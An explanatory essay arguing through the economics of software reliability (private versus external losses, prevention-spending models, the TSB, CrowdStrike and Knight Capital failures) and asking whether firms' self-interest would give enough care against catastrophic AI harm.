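# Whether firms' own losses made software reliable, and whether that incentive holds for catastrophic harm to others

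## The argument and the terms it uses

Firms that run on software pay for many of its failures themselves. When a bank's payment system stops, the bank loses business, compensates customers and pays engineers to fix the problem, so it has a reason to prevent the next failure. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect the same commercial pressure to make advanced AI systems safe. Others reply that this pressure made ordinary software reliable, to the extent that it did, because firms bore much of the damage from their own outages and from fraud, and that it weakens when the damage falls on strangers or on the whole world. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion, and some of its terms need defining first.

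### Two failures and who paid for them

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, which began to fail immediately. The faults affected every branch and a large part of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and normal service did not return until December. According to the Bank of England, TSB paid £32.7 million in redress to customers and £48.65 million in fines to two regulators. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the combined cost of remediation and compensation at £366 million and reports that the chief executive lost his job. If that figure includes the redress, the failure cost TSB about £415 million, including the fines.

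Criminals have taken over home routers, among other machines, to build Aisuru, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. Its operators use it to flood targets with so much traffic that they stop working. QiAnXin XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* put its size at about 300,000 devices. The operators taunted Totolink, a router maker whose update server had a security flaw. A patch closed the flaw, but the botnet stayed as large as before. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* lists routers from Totolink, Nexxt and Linksys among the machines that took part in attacks in October 2025.

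The damage fell on people other than the router's owner and maker. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, reported that the attacks were aimed mostly at internet providers that serve online gamers, and that they often disrupted connections well beyond those targets. Later that month, Krebs on Security (2025) quoted Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, as saying that outgoing attack traffic above one terabit per second, from equipment in customers' homes, disrupted broadband service for other people and broke hardware inside the providers' own routers. The household that owned a hijacked router may have noticed nothing, and its maker had to write a patch and perhaps lost some sales. This is usual with botnets, and *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011), a survey of research on the subject, observes that a hijacked computer typically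 does more harm to other machines than to its host.

### Losses, shares and precautions

The *private loss* from a failure is the part of the damage that the firm responsible pays itself, including lost sales and lost reputation. The *external loss* is the part that falls on anyone else and that the firm does not have to make good. "Responsible" means only that the firm was in a position to prevent the failure. The criminals behind a botnet are more to blame than any router maker, but nobody expects them to spend money on router security. Dividing the private loss by the total gives the *share borne*, or s:

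s = private loss / (private loss + external loss)

It lies between 0 and 1. A firm that pays £2 million of a £10 million loss has an s of 0.2.

The failure alone does not determine s. When TSB paid its customers £32.7 million, that sum moved from external loss to private loss. *Liability*, a legal duty to compensate those one has harmed, raises s wherever victims can enforce it. A fine paid to a regulator compensates no customer, so TSB's £48.65 million fine did not reduce its customers' remaining losses. But a bank that expects a fine has the same reason for care as one that expects a repair bill of that size, so a fine affects the firm as a higher s would. No one knows how much TSB's customers lost beyond the redress, in missed payments and hours on the telephone, so its s cannot be calculated exactly, but it was plainly far higher than that of a firm whose routers were used to attack strangers.

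External loss can also reach people who never chose the firm. In November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed its payments. Bank of America's and Citigroup's systems worked, but their customers who were dealing with a Chase account may also have had to wait, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

*Reliability* is how rarely a system fails in ordinary use, without an attacker. *Security* is how well it withstands people trying to make it fail. An outage at Barclays in January 2025 was a failure of reliability. The Independent reported that the bank told a parliamentary committee the cause was a software problem in its mainframe operating system, not a cyber attack. Over three days 56% of online payments failed, and the bank expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million in compensation, according to Computer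 Weekly's *Big bank systems down for over 800 hours in last two years*. Aisuru is a failure of security. A hijacked router may carry its owner's traffic perfectly well between attacks, so a good record of reliability doesn't show that a system is secure.

*Catastrophic harm* is harm too large for the responsible firm to pay for, up to human extinction. The threshold depends on how much the firm can pay, so taken literally, the definition includes any fire started by a shopkeeper with no money. The threshold is high for the leading AI developers because they include some of the most valuable companies in the world.

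Precautions differ in whom they protect. A *shared precaution* reduces both the firm's own losses and other people's. When a bank installs a second payment system to take over if the first fails, it avoids paying compensation and its customers avoid payday disruption. A *separate precaution* reduces only other people's losses. For example, a limit inside a router that stopped it from flooding strangers with traffic would do little for the maker or the owner. A firm with a low s may still take many shared precautions to protect itself, but it has no such motive to take separate ones.

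Moore and Anderson write that the internet protocols that succeeded, such as SSH, which protects remote logins, generally gave the firms that adopted them an immediate benefit. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address book, does little until many others have adopted it, and it was not widely used as of 2011.

Purely separate precautions are rare, because nearly any measure helps a firm's reputation. AI developers have taken some that come close. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such safeguards do nothing for a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

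### When the victims are customers who could leave

These definitions are hard to apply to cloud computing. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other firms, stopped online banking and payments at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. IBTimes UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks* advised people who had missed a payment to ask their bank to reverse any late fees and, if the harm lasted, to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that the bank had failed to protect them. It did not advise them to claim their losses from Amazon.

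Suppose that a provider in this position spends £1 million on repairs and refunds, while its customers lose £99 million that nobody refunds. The £99 million is external loss even though the customers have a contract with the provider, because the definition depends on who pays. The share the provider bears, s, is 0.01. Now suppose that some customers leave and the provider loses £50 million in profit. Its private loss rises to £51 million, the total loss to £150 million, and s to 0.34. The provider now has a much stronger reason to prevent the next outage, although the customers have recovered nothing.

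Customers who can judge the risk in advance put even more pressure on a firm, because they will pay less for a service they expect to fail. But they often cannot judge it. Moore and Anderson point out that buyers of security products cannot tell good ones from bad, so they refuse to pay extra for quality and vendors spend their money on marketing instead. Moving a bank's systems to another cloud is also slow and expensive, which weakens the bank's threat to leave. Electricity customers have even less leverage, since many have no other network to switch to. Moore and Anderson expect utilities to underinvest in protection because a long power cut would cost society far more than the utility would lose in revenue.

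A cloud outage therefore counts as an external loss, but part of that loss can come back to the provider if customers leave. Lloyds can leave AWS, and an account holder can leave Lloyds. A gamer whose connection fails because of a stranger's router did not buy the router, and so has no business to take elsewhere. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm either are not the developer's customers, like the gamer, or would be unable to switch to another company afterwards.

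### The four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Firms made software reliable largely because they bore the cost of its failures.
2. Where the cost falls on others, firms buy less protection.
3. A developer would bear only a tiny share of an AI catastrophe.
4. Nothing else, such as customers, reputation, self-preservation or law, makes up the difference.

Conclusion: the record of software reliability gives little reason to expect enough care against AI catastrophe.

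Premise 1 is a claim about causes, and the argument depends heavily on the word "largely". TSB's bill included fines, so even in that case legal penalties added to the pressure from the market. If regulation or better engineering tools were the main reason software became reliable across the industry, then the record gives little evidence about the effect of private losses, and whether it carries over to AI depends on whether those other causes also apply there.

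Under premise 2, a firm buys less protection than the same firm would if it had to pay for the whole loss. Moore and Anderson hold the more general view that systems tend to fail when the people who protect them are not the people who suffer from the failure. Their survey, however, includes a model by Böhme and Moore in which a firm that does not know where the next attack will come may protect too little even when it bears every loss itself. Weak protection alone therefore does not show that others bear part of the loss. The survey also covers models by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang in which players who act only in their own interest often end up only slightly worse off than they would under the best joint plan. The direction of the effect is much less in doubt than its size, which depends on how spending on protection responds to s.

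"Tiny share" in premise 3 refers to a proportion, not a sum. A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe would lose everything it had, which is a strong reason for care by any ordinary standard, but its s could still be close to zero. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a firm's effective liability is limited to what it can pay, and the victims absorb the rest. Once the harm exceeds that limit, a larger disaster costs the firm no more.

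Premise 4 overlaps with premise 3, because private loss already includes the sales and reputation that a developer would lose after a disaster. But premise 4 also covers pressure that acts before one. Buyers might avoid a careless developer, its staff might fear for their own lives, or a law might require precautions. Premise 4 is the hardest of the four to establish, because a single sufficient source of pressure would make it false.

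The conclusion is about what the software record is evidence for, so it is weaker than a prediction that developers will be careless. Someone who thinks fear of dying will keep developers careful rejects premise 4 but can still accept the conclusion, because decades of bank software provide no evidence about that fear.

### Who holds which view

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that market forces will in many cases give firms enough incentive to prevent accidents, with safety regulation filling the gaps. Bengio and colleagues see a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product doesn't include all the harm it does to society.

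Bengio and colleagues argue that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. In their example, people use an AI system to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent, and the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. They argue that competition weakens the incentive further, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. It is also unclear whether existing liability law would correct this. Victims can sue, but a harm may be hard to trace to any one design choice, and responsibility is spread among those who develop the model, build applications on it, deploy it and use it.

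This supports premise 2 better than premise 3. A large developer could afford to compensate the victims of such images if courts ordered it to, so s is low in that example because the harm is hard to trace and the case is hard to prove. Premise 3 depends on the size of the harm, since a catastrophe might be easy to trace to one company and still cost more than that company could pay.

### What the argument leaves open

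The argument does not assume that firms are malicious. The regulators who fined TSB found that it had organised and controlled its project badly, not that it meant to harm its customers, and a well-meaning firm can neglect a danger that never appears in its accounts. The argument also does not imply that an AI catastrophe is likely. It concerns how much care a firm has reason to take against a given risk, and that question arises whether one puts the chance at one in a million or one in ten.

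Premise 1 also requires only that firms' systems would have failed more often if somebody else had borne the losses, not that software is safe today. Such systems still fail. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a post on a blog about system failures, lists nine outages from a single week of November 2026, at Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and the American air traffic authority among others, and found no report that attributed any of them to an attack. In Britain, nine banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of outages in two years, according to BBC News' *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*, which averages about half of one percent of the time for each institution.

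## How much a firm spends on prevention when it pays only part of the loss

Under premise 2, firms spend less on prevention when others bear the loss from a failure. How much less depends on how quickly extra spending reduces the risk. In the main example below, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss spends half as much as one that bears all of it, and leaves ten times as much risk.

### The firm's choice

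Suppose a failure would cost L in total, and the firm would pay the share s of that. If the firm spends nothing on prevention, the chance of failure is p0. Suppose also that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. After the firm has spent x, the chance of failure is then

p(x) = p0·e^(−kx)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how effective the spending is. The firm chooses x to make its own expected cost as small as possible. That cost is its spending plus the loss it expects to pay:

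x + p(x)·s·L

One more dollar of prevention reduces the firm's expected loss by k·p(x)·s·L. The firm keeps spending while this saving is more than a dollar, and stops when k·p(x)·s·L = 1. Rearranging gives the risk that remains:

p(x*) = 1/(k·s·L)

Putting the formula for p(x) back in and taking logarithms gives the spending:

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·s·L)

If this number is negative, the firm spends nothing. Spending depends on the logarithm of the share s, while risk is inversely proportional to s. So when s falls to a tenth of its old value, spending falls by a fixed amount but risk grows tenfold.

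Suppose a $10 billion loss has a 10% chance of happening if the firm spends nothing on prevention, and each $10 million it spends divides the remaining risk by e, a cut of about 63%.

| Share borne (s) | Spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $46 million | 0.1% | $0 |
| 10% | $23 million | 1% | $90 million |
| 1% | $0 | 10% | $990 million |

Spending falls slowly as a firm's share of the loss shrinks, because the first measures remove most of the risk. The first $10 million cuts the risk from 10% to 3.7%, while the fifth $10 million cuts it from 0.18% to 0.07%. A firm with a small share still buys the early measures but skips the late ones. With $10 billion at stake, though, the late measures prevent more expected loss than they cost. A firm that pays 10% of the loss spends $23 million less on prevention than one that pays all of it, and this adds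 $90 million to the expected loss.

The difference would not show in the firm's own accounts. A 0.1% chance of paying $10 billion and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion both give an expected loss of $10 million. If the firm spends anything on prevention, it stops when its own expected loss has fallen to 1/k, whatever share of the loss it pays.

The formula for the remaining risk also doesn't include the starting risk, p0. If a technical advance halved p0 to 5% at no cost, the firm with a 10% share would cut its prevention budget by about $7 million and leave the same 1% risk, so outsiders would gain nothing.

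### When the firm spends nothing

The first dollar of prevention saves the firm k·p0·s·L. If that is less than a dollar, the firm has no reason to spend anything, because later dollars save even less. In the example, the firm breaks even on the first dollar when its share of the loss is exactly 1%. At a share of 0.5%, the first dollar would save the firm 50 cents, although it would save everyone together $100.

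The firm weighs the cost of prevention against its private loss, s·L, and in the example it spends nothing unless that loss exceeds $100 million. A small share of a very large loss can therefore still lead a firm to spend something on prevention. A firm that bore 1% of a $100 billion loss would have $1 billion at stake, so it would spend $23 million and leave a 1% risk. This holds only while the firm can pay its share, because its private loss can't exceed its assets, however large L becomes.

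### If safety is harder to buy

The logarithm comes from the assumption that every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Safety work may instead become less effective as the easy improvements run out. A power law describes this:

p(x) = c·x^(−β)

With β = 1, the firm must double its spending each time it wants to halve the risk. The same calculation as before gives

x* = (β·c·s·L)^(1/(1+β))

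so spending is proportional to s^(1/(1+β)), and the remaining risk is proportional to s^(−β/(1+β)). Keep the $10 billion loss and β = 1, and set c at $10,000 so that a firm bearing the whole loss again leaves a 0.1% risk. That firm spends $10 million. With a 10% share it spends $3.2 million and leaves a risk of 0.32%, and with a 1% share it spends $1 million and leaves 1%.

At a 10% share, the firm now spends about two thirds less than if it bore the whole loss, compared with half less in the first example. But the risk roughly triples, whereas before it rose tenfold. The firm also never stops spending entirely, because under this formula the first few dollars are extremely effective. This is unrealistic, since the formula gives a probability above 1 for budgets under $10,000.

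The effect of a low share on risk depends heavily on β. When a firm's share of the loss drops from 100% to 1%, the risk rises about 32-fold if β is 3, but less than fivefold if β is one half. A low share therefore harms outsiders most where safety work is most effective. Where money buys little safety, even a firm that bore the whole loss would leave much of the risk in place. A firm's safety budget is also a poor guide to the harm done by its low share, because the budget falls least where the risk rises most.

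Nobody knows which curve fits the prevention of AI catastrophes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain. It uses a power law for everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, and excludes catastrophic risks.

### Gordon and Loeb's model

Computer security researchers have long analysed prevention this way. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) considered a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with some probability and, if it occurs, succeeds with a probability they call the vulnerability. The firm can reduce the vulnerability but not the probability of an attack, and it counts only its own losses.

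They solved the problem for two families of curves, one a power law and the other exponential. In both, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it did nothing. The exponential formula above has the same ceiling, because spending divided by the firm's expected loss is ln(u)/u, where u = k·p0·s·L, and this is never larger than 1/e. In the first example, the firm that bears the whole loss spends $46 million against an expected loss of $1 billion, or 4.6%. The firm with a 10% share spends $23 million against $100 million, or 23%. The second firm spends a larger fraction of its own expected loss but leaves ten times as much risk, so that fraction does not measure how well a firm protects other people.

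Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may sensibly spend nothing on its most vulnerable information, because in their exponential family that information is too expensive to protect. In their example, a firm with $400,000 at stake, already adjusted for the chance of an attack, spends money only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. That firm bears the whole loss. If it bore less than about 68%, the same formula would give a budget of zero at every level of vulnerability. A modest fall in its share of the loss can therefore lead a firm near that threshold to stop spending.

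The 37% ceiling depends on the firm being able to buy security in small amounts. A firm should spend $90 million on a single purchase if it would eliminate an expected loss of $100 million. Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs also widen the range of cases in which a firm buys nothing. In the first example, if the smallest useful safety programme cost $30 million, the firm would buy no protection until it bore about 3.2% of the loss, instead of 1%.

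Gordon and Loeb later extended the model to external losses in a paper with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. The paper appears in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report. The report's example of an external loss is the sales lost by a supplier or business partner infected with malware from the firm.

Once L includes everyone's losses, the ceiling on spending is 37% of the total expected loss, so it rises by 37% of the expected external loss. That rise is a poor guide to how much more the firm should spend. For the firm that bears 10% of the loss, counting outsiders' losses raises the ceiling from $37 million to $368 million, but the best budget rises only from $23 million to $46 million.

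### Shared and separate precautions

All the spending so far has been on shared precautions, which can protect outsiders well even when s is small. The firm with a 10% share spends its $23 million only to protect itself, but this also reduces the expected loss to others from $900 million to $90 million.

Suppose the firm could also pay $10 million for a measure that would halve the $9 billion of damage to outsiders without making the failure any less likely. With a 1% risk remaining, the measure would save outsiders $45 million on average. The firm would save nothing, so it wouldn't buy the measure. Even a firm that bore 90% of the total loss would refuse a measure that reduced only outsiders' losses.

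Some measures protect only the firm. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang in which players can choose between protecting themselves, such as with firewalls and patches, and limiting their own damage, such as with backups. Protection also helps other players, but a backup helps only its owner. If backups halved the private loss of the firm with a 10% share, from $1 billion to $500 million, the firm would cut its prevention budget from $23 million to $16 million, and the risk would double to 2%. The firm would be better off, but outsiders would face twice the expected loss.

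How much an AI developer's self-interest protects the public therefore depends on how much the work that prevents ordinary failures also prevents catastrophes. Making a model follow its users' instructions more reliably helps sales and may also make some catastrophes less likely. The safeguards against biological weapons that companies added in 2025 help sales much less. A developer could be very good at making its models reliable and still have little commercial reason to add such safeguards.

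### Checking the work of AI agents

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It argues that agents' work is becoming very cheap while checking it remains expensive, because checking takes experienced people's time. In its model, the cost of checking a task falls with the expert's experience and rises with the expert's wage and the time a mistake takes to show. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error but years for a bad investment.

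The firm sets a limit, B, on what it will pay to check a task. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ·(1 − τ)·(1 − q(B))·A

Here C(B) is the cost of checking, A is the amount of work that agents do, and q(B) is the fraction of that work that people can check within the limit. Alignment, τ, measures how closely the agents do what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. Catalini and colleagues call ℓ the priced liability wedge. It measures how much the firm itself loses from unchecked failures, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, penalties or damage to its reputation, so it plays the same role as s in the earlier formula.

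The firm raises B until the cost of further checking equals the liability that checking would avoid. It checks more when ℓ is higher or when agents do more work. As ℓ approaches zero, checking falls to the lowest feasible level.

With a lower limit, the firm checks fewer tasks. If experts' wages and experience are the same across tasks, it first stops checking those whose mistakes take longest to appear, though it still uses agents for them. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to keep checking agents' work in fields such as healthcare and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm, but expect this checking to disappear where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak.

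In this model, the firm also checks less when its agents are better aligned, because they expose it to less liability. The earlier formula was an extreme case, in which the firm cut its budget until the risk returned to its original level. Part of the benefit of safer technology can therefore go to the firm as savings on checking.

Firms might instead use AI to check AI, which would be much cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. More work would then pass inspection, but the errors that both systems miss would remain.

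The paper sketches this part of the theory and leaves the full treatment to a later version. The sketch shows whether liability increases or decreases checking, but not by how much. The amount depends on how quickly q rises with B, just as the earlier results depended on k and β.

### Where the assumptions fail

These models assume that the firm knows the probabilities. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find them, and that very large losses are also hard to estimate. In the exponential formula, a mistake about the starting risk has the same effect on spending as a change in the share borne, because the formula multiplies p0 by s. Suppose a firm bears the whole $10 billion loss but believes the starting risk is 1% when it is really 10%. It will spend $23 million and leave a 1% risk, just as a firm that knew the true risk and bore a tenth of the loss would. Conversely, a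 firm with a 10% share that overestimated the starting risk tenfold would spend the full $46 million.

Experience does not easily correct such mistakes. Nobody sees the breaches that prevention stops, so a manager can only compare actual losses with a guess at what they would have been. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* makes this point and predicts that firms will underinvest until they suffer a major breach. Waiting can be reasonable. In Böhme and Moore's model, which Moore and Anderson describe, an uncertain defender may protect little at first, see what fails, and then fix it. But this only makes sense if the firm can survive the first failure and repair the damage.

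Gordon and Loeb also make the doubtful assumption that a firm has a single decision-maker, leaving out conflicts between senior managers and the head of information security. According to the Maryland report, senior executives generally prefer projects that bring in revenue to projects that avoid costs, and the people who ask for security money often have little financial training. A firm may therefore spend less on security than is in its own interest. In another paper in the report, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou say that government incentives work only to the extent that firms are able and willing to spend more, and that the result also depends on whether firms already use the best mix of security measures.

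Several organisations often control the same risk. The economist Hal Varian, in an analysis summarised by Moore and Anderson, compared systems whose safety depends on everyone's combined effort with systems that are only as safe as their least careful member. Adding members makes the first kind more reliable and the second kind less reliable. If any one of several AI developers could cause the same catastrophe, their situation is closer to the second kind, and a careful developer would still be exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Raising one firm's share of the loss would then do little for overall safety unless the others' shares rose too.

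Finally, the formulas assume that a firm treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Gordon and Loeb think this is reasonable for most security decisions but unrealistic for immense losses, which their model excludes. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more, so the formulas probably give too low a figure for a company whose survival is at stake. But this dislike of risk applies only to losses the firm would pay itself. If a firm with $50 billion in assets would pay only $100 million of a $10 billion loss, its dislike of risk would add little to its spending.

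## Whether the cost of outages made software reliable

In the 1970s many computer scientists expected errors in code to limit how large programs could grow. Tony Hoare, who spent his career on methods for proving programs correct, was one of them. By the 1990s the prediction had failed, and in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why.

Hoare roughly estimated that professional programmers delivered code with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a telephone exchange running ten million lines would contain between 10,000 and 100,000 errors, any of which could in principle wreck the whole system. But the exchanges kept running while engineers updated their software thousands of times a year. Hoare also cites Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths that involved dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten,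 mostly in a couple of incidents where programs miscalculated radiation doses for cancer patients. Mathematical proof could not explain this record, because hardly anyone had proved a real program correct.

### Hoare's explanations

Hoare gives much of the credit to management. Companies had learned to have experienced colleagues review a project at each stage, from the specification to the finished code, and a designer who failed to convince them had to redo the work. He also credits testing, though mainly for what it reveals about people and methods. Many companies rebuilt their whole system every night and ran a large set of tests on it, including every test that had ever caught a bug. If the new version failed, the old one stayed in use.

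Debugging removed the errors that users met often and left a far larger number that rarely caused harm. Cheap hardware let programmers over-engineer, for example by checking again for a problem that other code should already have caught. Some systems ran extra programs that looked for implausible data and reset it, which lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. Better programming languages also let the computer reject many mistakes before a program ran.

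This list explains how firms made software reliable, but premise 1 is about why they paid for it. Hoare addresses that in a single sentence, writing that in every branch of commerce and industry, error rates have fallen dramatically when the cost of errors returned from the customer to whoever caused them. He gives no figures, and the sentence implies that customers had been paying until then. He is more specific about a cost that software companies always bore. Their programmers estimated that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, and Hoare calls this probably the strongest commercial argument for investing in reliability.

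That argument weakens as a product matures. Hoare considers a system in which customers find 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur only about once in 5,000 years. Such a system would contain about 500,000 errors. If the supplier fixed every error customers found, removing a fifth of the total would take 1,000 years, so the supplier and its customers are both better off leaving the errors alone. But the supplier often releases a new version before the old one reaches this stage, and the error rate jumps again. According to Hoare, customers accept the trouble as necessary for progress, and the supplier covers its own costs from the profit on the sale.

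### How Google decides how reliable to be

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from Google, which openly calculates how much reliability is worth to it. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes how managers and engineers choose a target for each service, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet that target.

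The difference between the target and 100% is the service's *error budget*. If the target for a quarter is 99.999%, the budget is 0.001% of requests, and a fault that causes 0.0002% of requests to fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop for a while and the company puts more work into testing and resilience. Google judges developers largely by how fast they release features and reliability engineers by how well the service runs, and the error budget settles the standing dispute between them.

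Google doesn't aim for the highest reliability it could achieve, because one more improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. In the chapter's example, a service earns $1 million and its managers consider raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99%. The service would answer another 0.09% of requests, so the improvement is worth

$1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900

If it costs less than $900, it is worth making. If it costs more, it isn't.

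This is the same rule as in the models of prevention spending, and it counts only the firm's revenue. Suppose that for every dollar of sales the firm loses in an outage, its customers lose $20 worth of work. The improvement would then be worth $18,900 to the firm and its customers together. Only $900 of that, less than 5%, would go to the firm, so it would not spend $1,000 on the improvement.

Some of the customers' losses affect Google's decision indirectly. Its managers consider what users expect, whether users pay for the service and how reliable competitors are. For the business versions of Gmail and Google's other office programs, the company might set a target of 99.9% availability and sign a contract with penalties for missing it. The chapter also lists harm to users, lost trust and bad press among the effects of a failure, but Google finds these hard to measure and mostly tracks downtime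 instead.

Differences between Google's own products support premise 1 better than the $900 example does. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower reliability target than its business products, because the site was growing quickly and new features mattered more. Commercial stakes explain the difference well, and a lack of tools or skill is unlikely to, because the same company chose both targets. Google applies the same reasoning to Bigtable, a storage system that its own teams use. A version with less spare capacity, for work that can wait, may cost 10% to 50% as much as the version for live services. When teams can see the price, they have a reason to choose the cheapest version that meets their needs.

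But this is Google's description of its own practice, and Google is a favourable case. In its advertising business, a failed request is a lost sale, so an outage immediately reduces its revenue. Many software firms, by contrast, are paid before customers discover the bugs.

### Who paid for the bugs

Hoare had long speculated that a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade managers to have programs proved correct. In *Retrospective* (2009), he reports that this never happened. When a bug destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight in 1996, the managers first responded by testing more. Hoare writes that if a case ever reached court, a firm could always defend itself by showing that it had followed state-of-the-art practice. The industry became interested in proof only when hackers began to exploit errors that no reasonable test would find.

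This is evidence against lawsuits as a cause of reliability, but not against private losses in general. The Ariane managers responded to an expensive failure, though with tests instead of proofs. Hoare thinks the prospect of lower costs changes practice far more effectively than fear. But he also writes that programming errors cost tens of billions of dollars a year and that users bear most of that in small but frequent amounts, which weakens premise 1 more.

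He attributes the estimate to a report from the US Department of Commerce, apparently *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), from the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST hired RTI, a research institute, to survey software developers and users in two industries and estimate what poor testing cost each group every year. RTI then scaled the results up to the whole economy based on the number of employees.

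| Industry | Cost to developers | Cost to users | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and aerospace | $0.37 billion | $1.47 billion | 20% |
| Financial services | $2.34 billion | $1.01 billion | 70% |
| Whole US economy | $21.2 billion | $38.3 billion | 36% |

Users therefore bore most of the cost in the economy as a whole, as Hoare says, but not in finance. Developers of financial software told RTI that they mainly sell certainty that a product will do its job. Their products work in real time, so a failure can badly damage their reputation. This fits premise 1, since the developers who had the most to lose from failures also spent the most dealing with errors. But RTI interviewed only four developers in that industry, and makers of routers and switches account for $1.9 billion of the $2.34 billion.

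The 36% is not the share borne, s, because it compares developers' extra work on testing and repair with users' spending on avoiding errors and limiting the damage. NIST also left out failures of critical systems that could kill people or cause other extreme losses. Weiss, in Science News, points out that the estimate omits home and government users. StickyMinds' *Real Money* adds that the estimate covers the cost of fixing defects but not the wider losses to a business. Most of these omissions are losses to users, so developers probably bore less than 36% of the total.

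The study also estimated that realistic improvements in testing would save developers $10.6 billion a year and users $11.7 billion, so a developer who considered only its own savings would count just under half of the benefit. Yet the industry had not made these improvements even for its own share of the savings. NIST blames the rush to release products before competitors and the need for common standards, which work only if many firms adopt them. If developers' own losses on this scale did not lead to better testing, they can hardly have been sufficient to make software reliable.

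Contracts leave many of the losses with the customer, and NIST lists vendors' limited liability among the reasons for poor software quality. A typical software licence disclaims any promise that the program will work without errors and limits damages to roughly what the customer paid. Cloud providers usually offer *service credits*, which are discounts on the bill when the service misses its target. If a customer pays $10,000 a month and receives a 10% credit after an outage that cost it $500,000, the provider gives up $1,000, or 0.2% of the customer's loss. The credit depends on the size of the bill, so a hospital and a hobbyist with the same bill would receive the same amount. A provider's main financial reason to prevent outages is therefore the risk of losing customers.

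### Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and Horizon

In August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, installed faulty software that flooded the market with unintended orders. The firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. Outside investors had to rescue it, and it merged with a rival within a year. Knight paid for nearly all of the damage itself, and many of the traders who took the other side of its orders made money. It had about as much reason to be careful as a firm can have, and it still released the faulty software. Making a firm bear most of the losses from its failures therefore does not guarantee reliable software, although we cannot tell from one failure how many others the same incentive prevented.

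CrowdStrike, a security company, released a flawed update to its Falcon software on 19 July 2024. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, the update disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion. It disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency telephone lines. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst affected, said it lost about $500 million and cancelled more than 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

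The courts have so far made CrowdStrike pay little of this loss. In June 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers, who have appealed. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that he found that a federal law on airline deregulation barred their claims. In January 2026 the same judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders, who had cited former employees in alleging that the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. He ruled that the shareholders had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, which is separate from whether the testing was adequate.

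Delta's own suit has done better, as a Georgia state judge let the airline pursue most of its case in May 2025. The case was still pending in January 2026. If Delta won its full $500 million, and the $5.4 billion estimate includes that loss, CrowdStrike would pay about 9% of the estimated total. CrowdStrike may also have paid some customers privately. United Airlines' insurer told a court that third parties had already fully compensated United for the losses it claimed, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. This is weak evidence because the insurer was arguing that it owed United nothing.

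CrowdStrike's lasting private loss was probably much smaller than the fall in its share price suggests. The shares fell 32% in 11 days, which removed $25 billion of market value, far more than the estimated loss to customers. Counting that whole fall as the company's loss would put its s above 0.8, but the fall reflected only investors' guess at future losses, and the shares regained their old price within a year. Still, a fall of that size would frighten any board, and CrowdStrike promised after the outage to release such updates in stages. Google's chapter had already called it a best practice to try a new release on a small group of machines first.

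Not every other firm learned from CrowdStrike's mistake. One firm's loss warns its competitors but costs them nothing. In November 2025 a small change to a configuration file spread across the network of Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, and caused the company's worst outage in six years. Computer Weekly notes the resemblance to the CrowdStrike incident.

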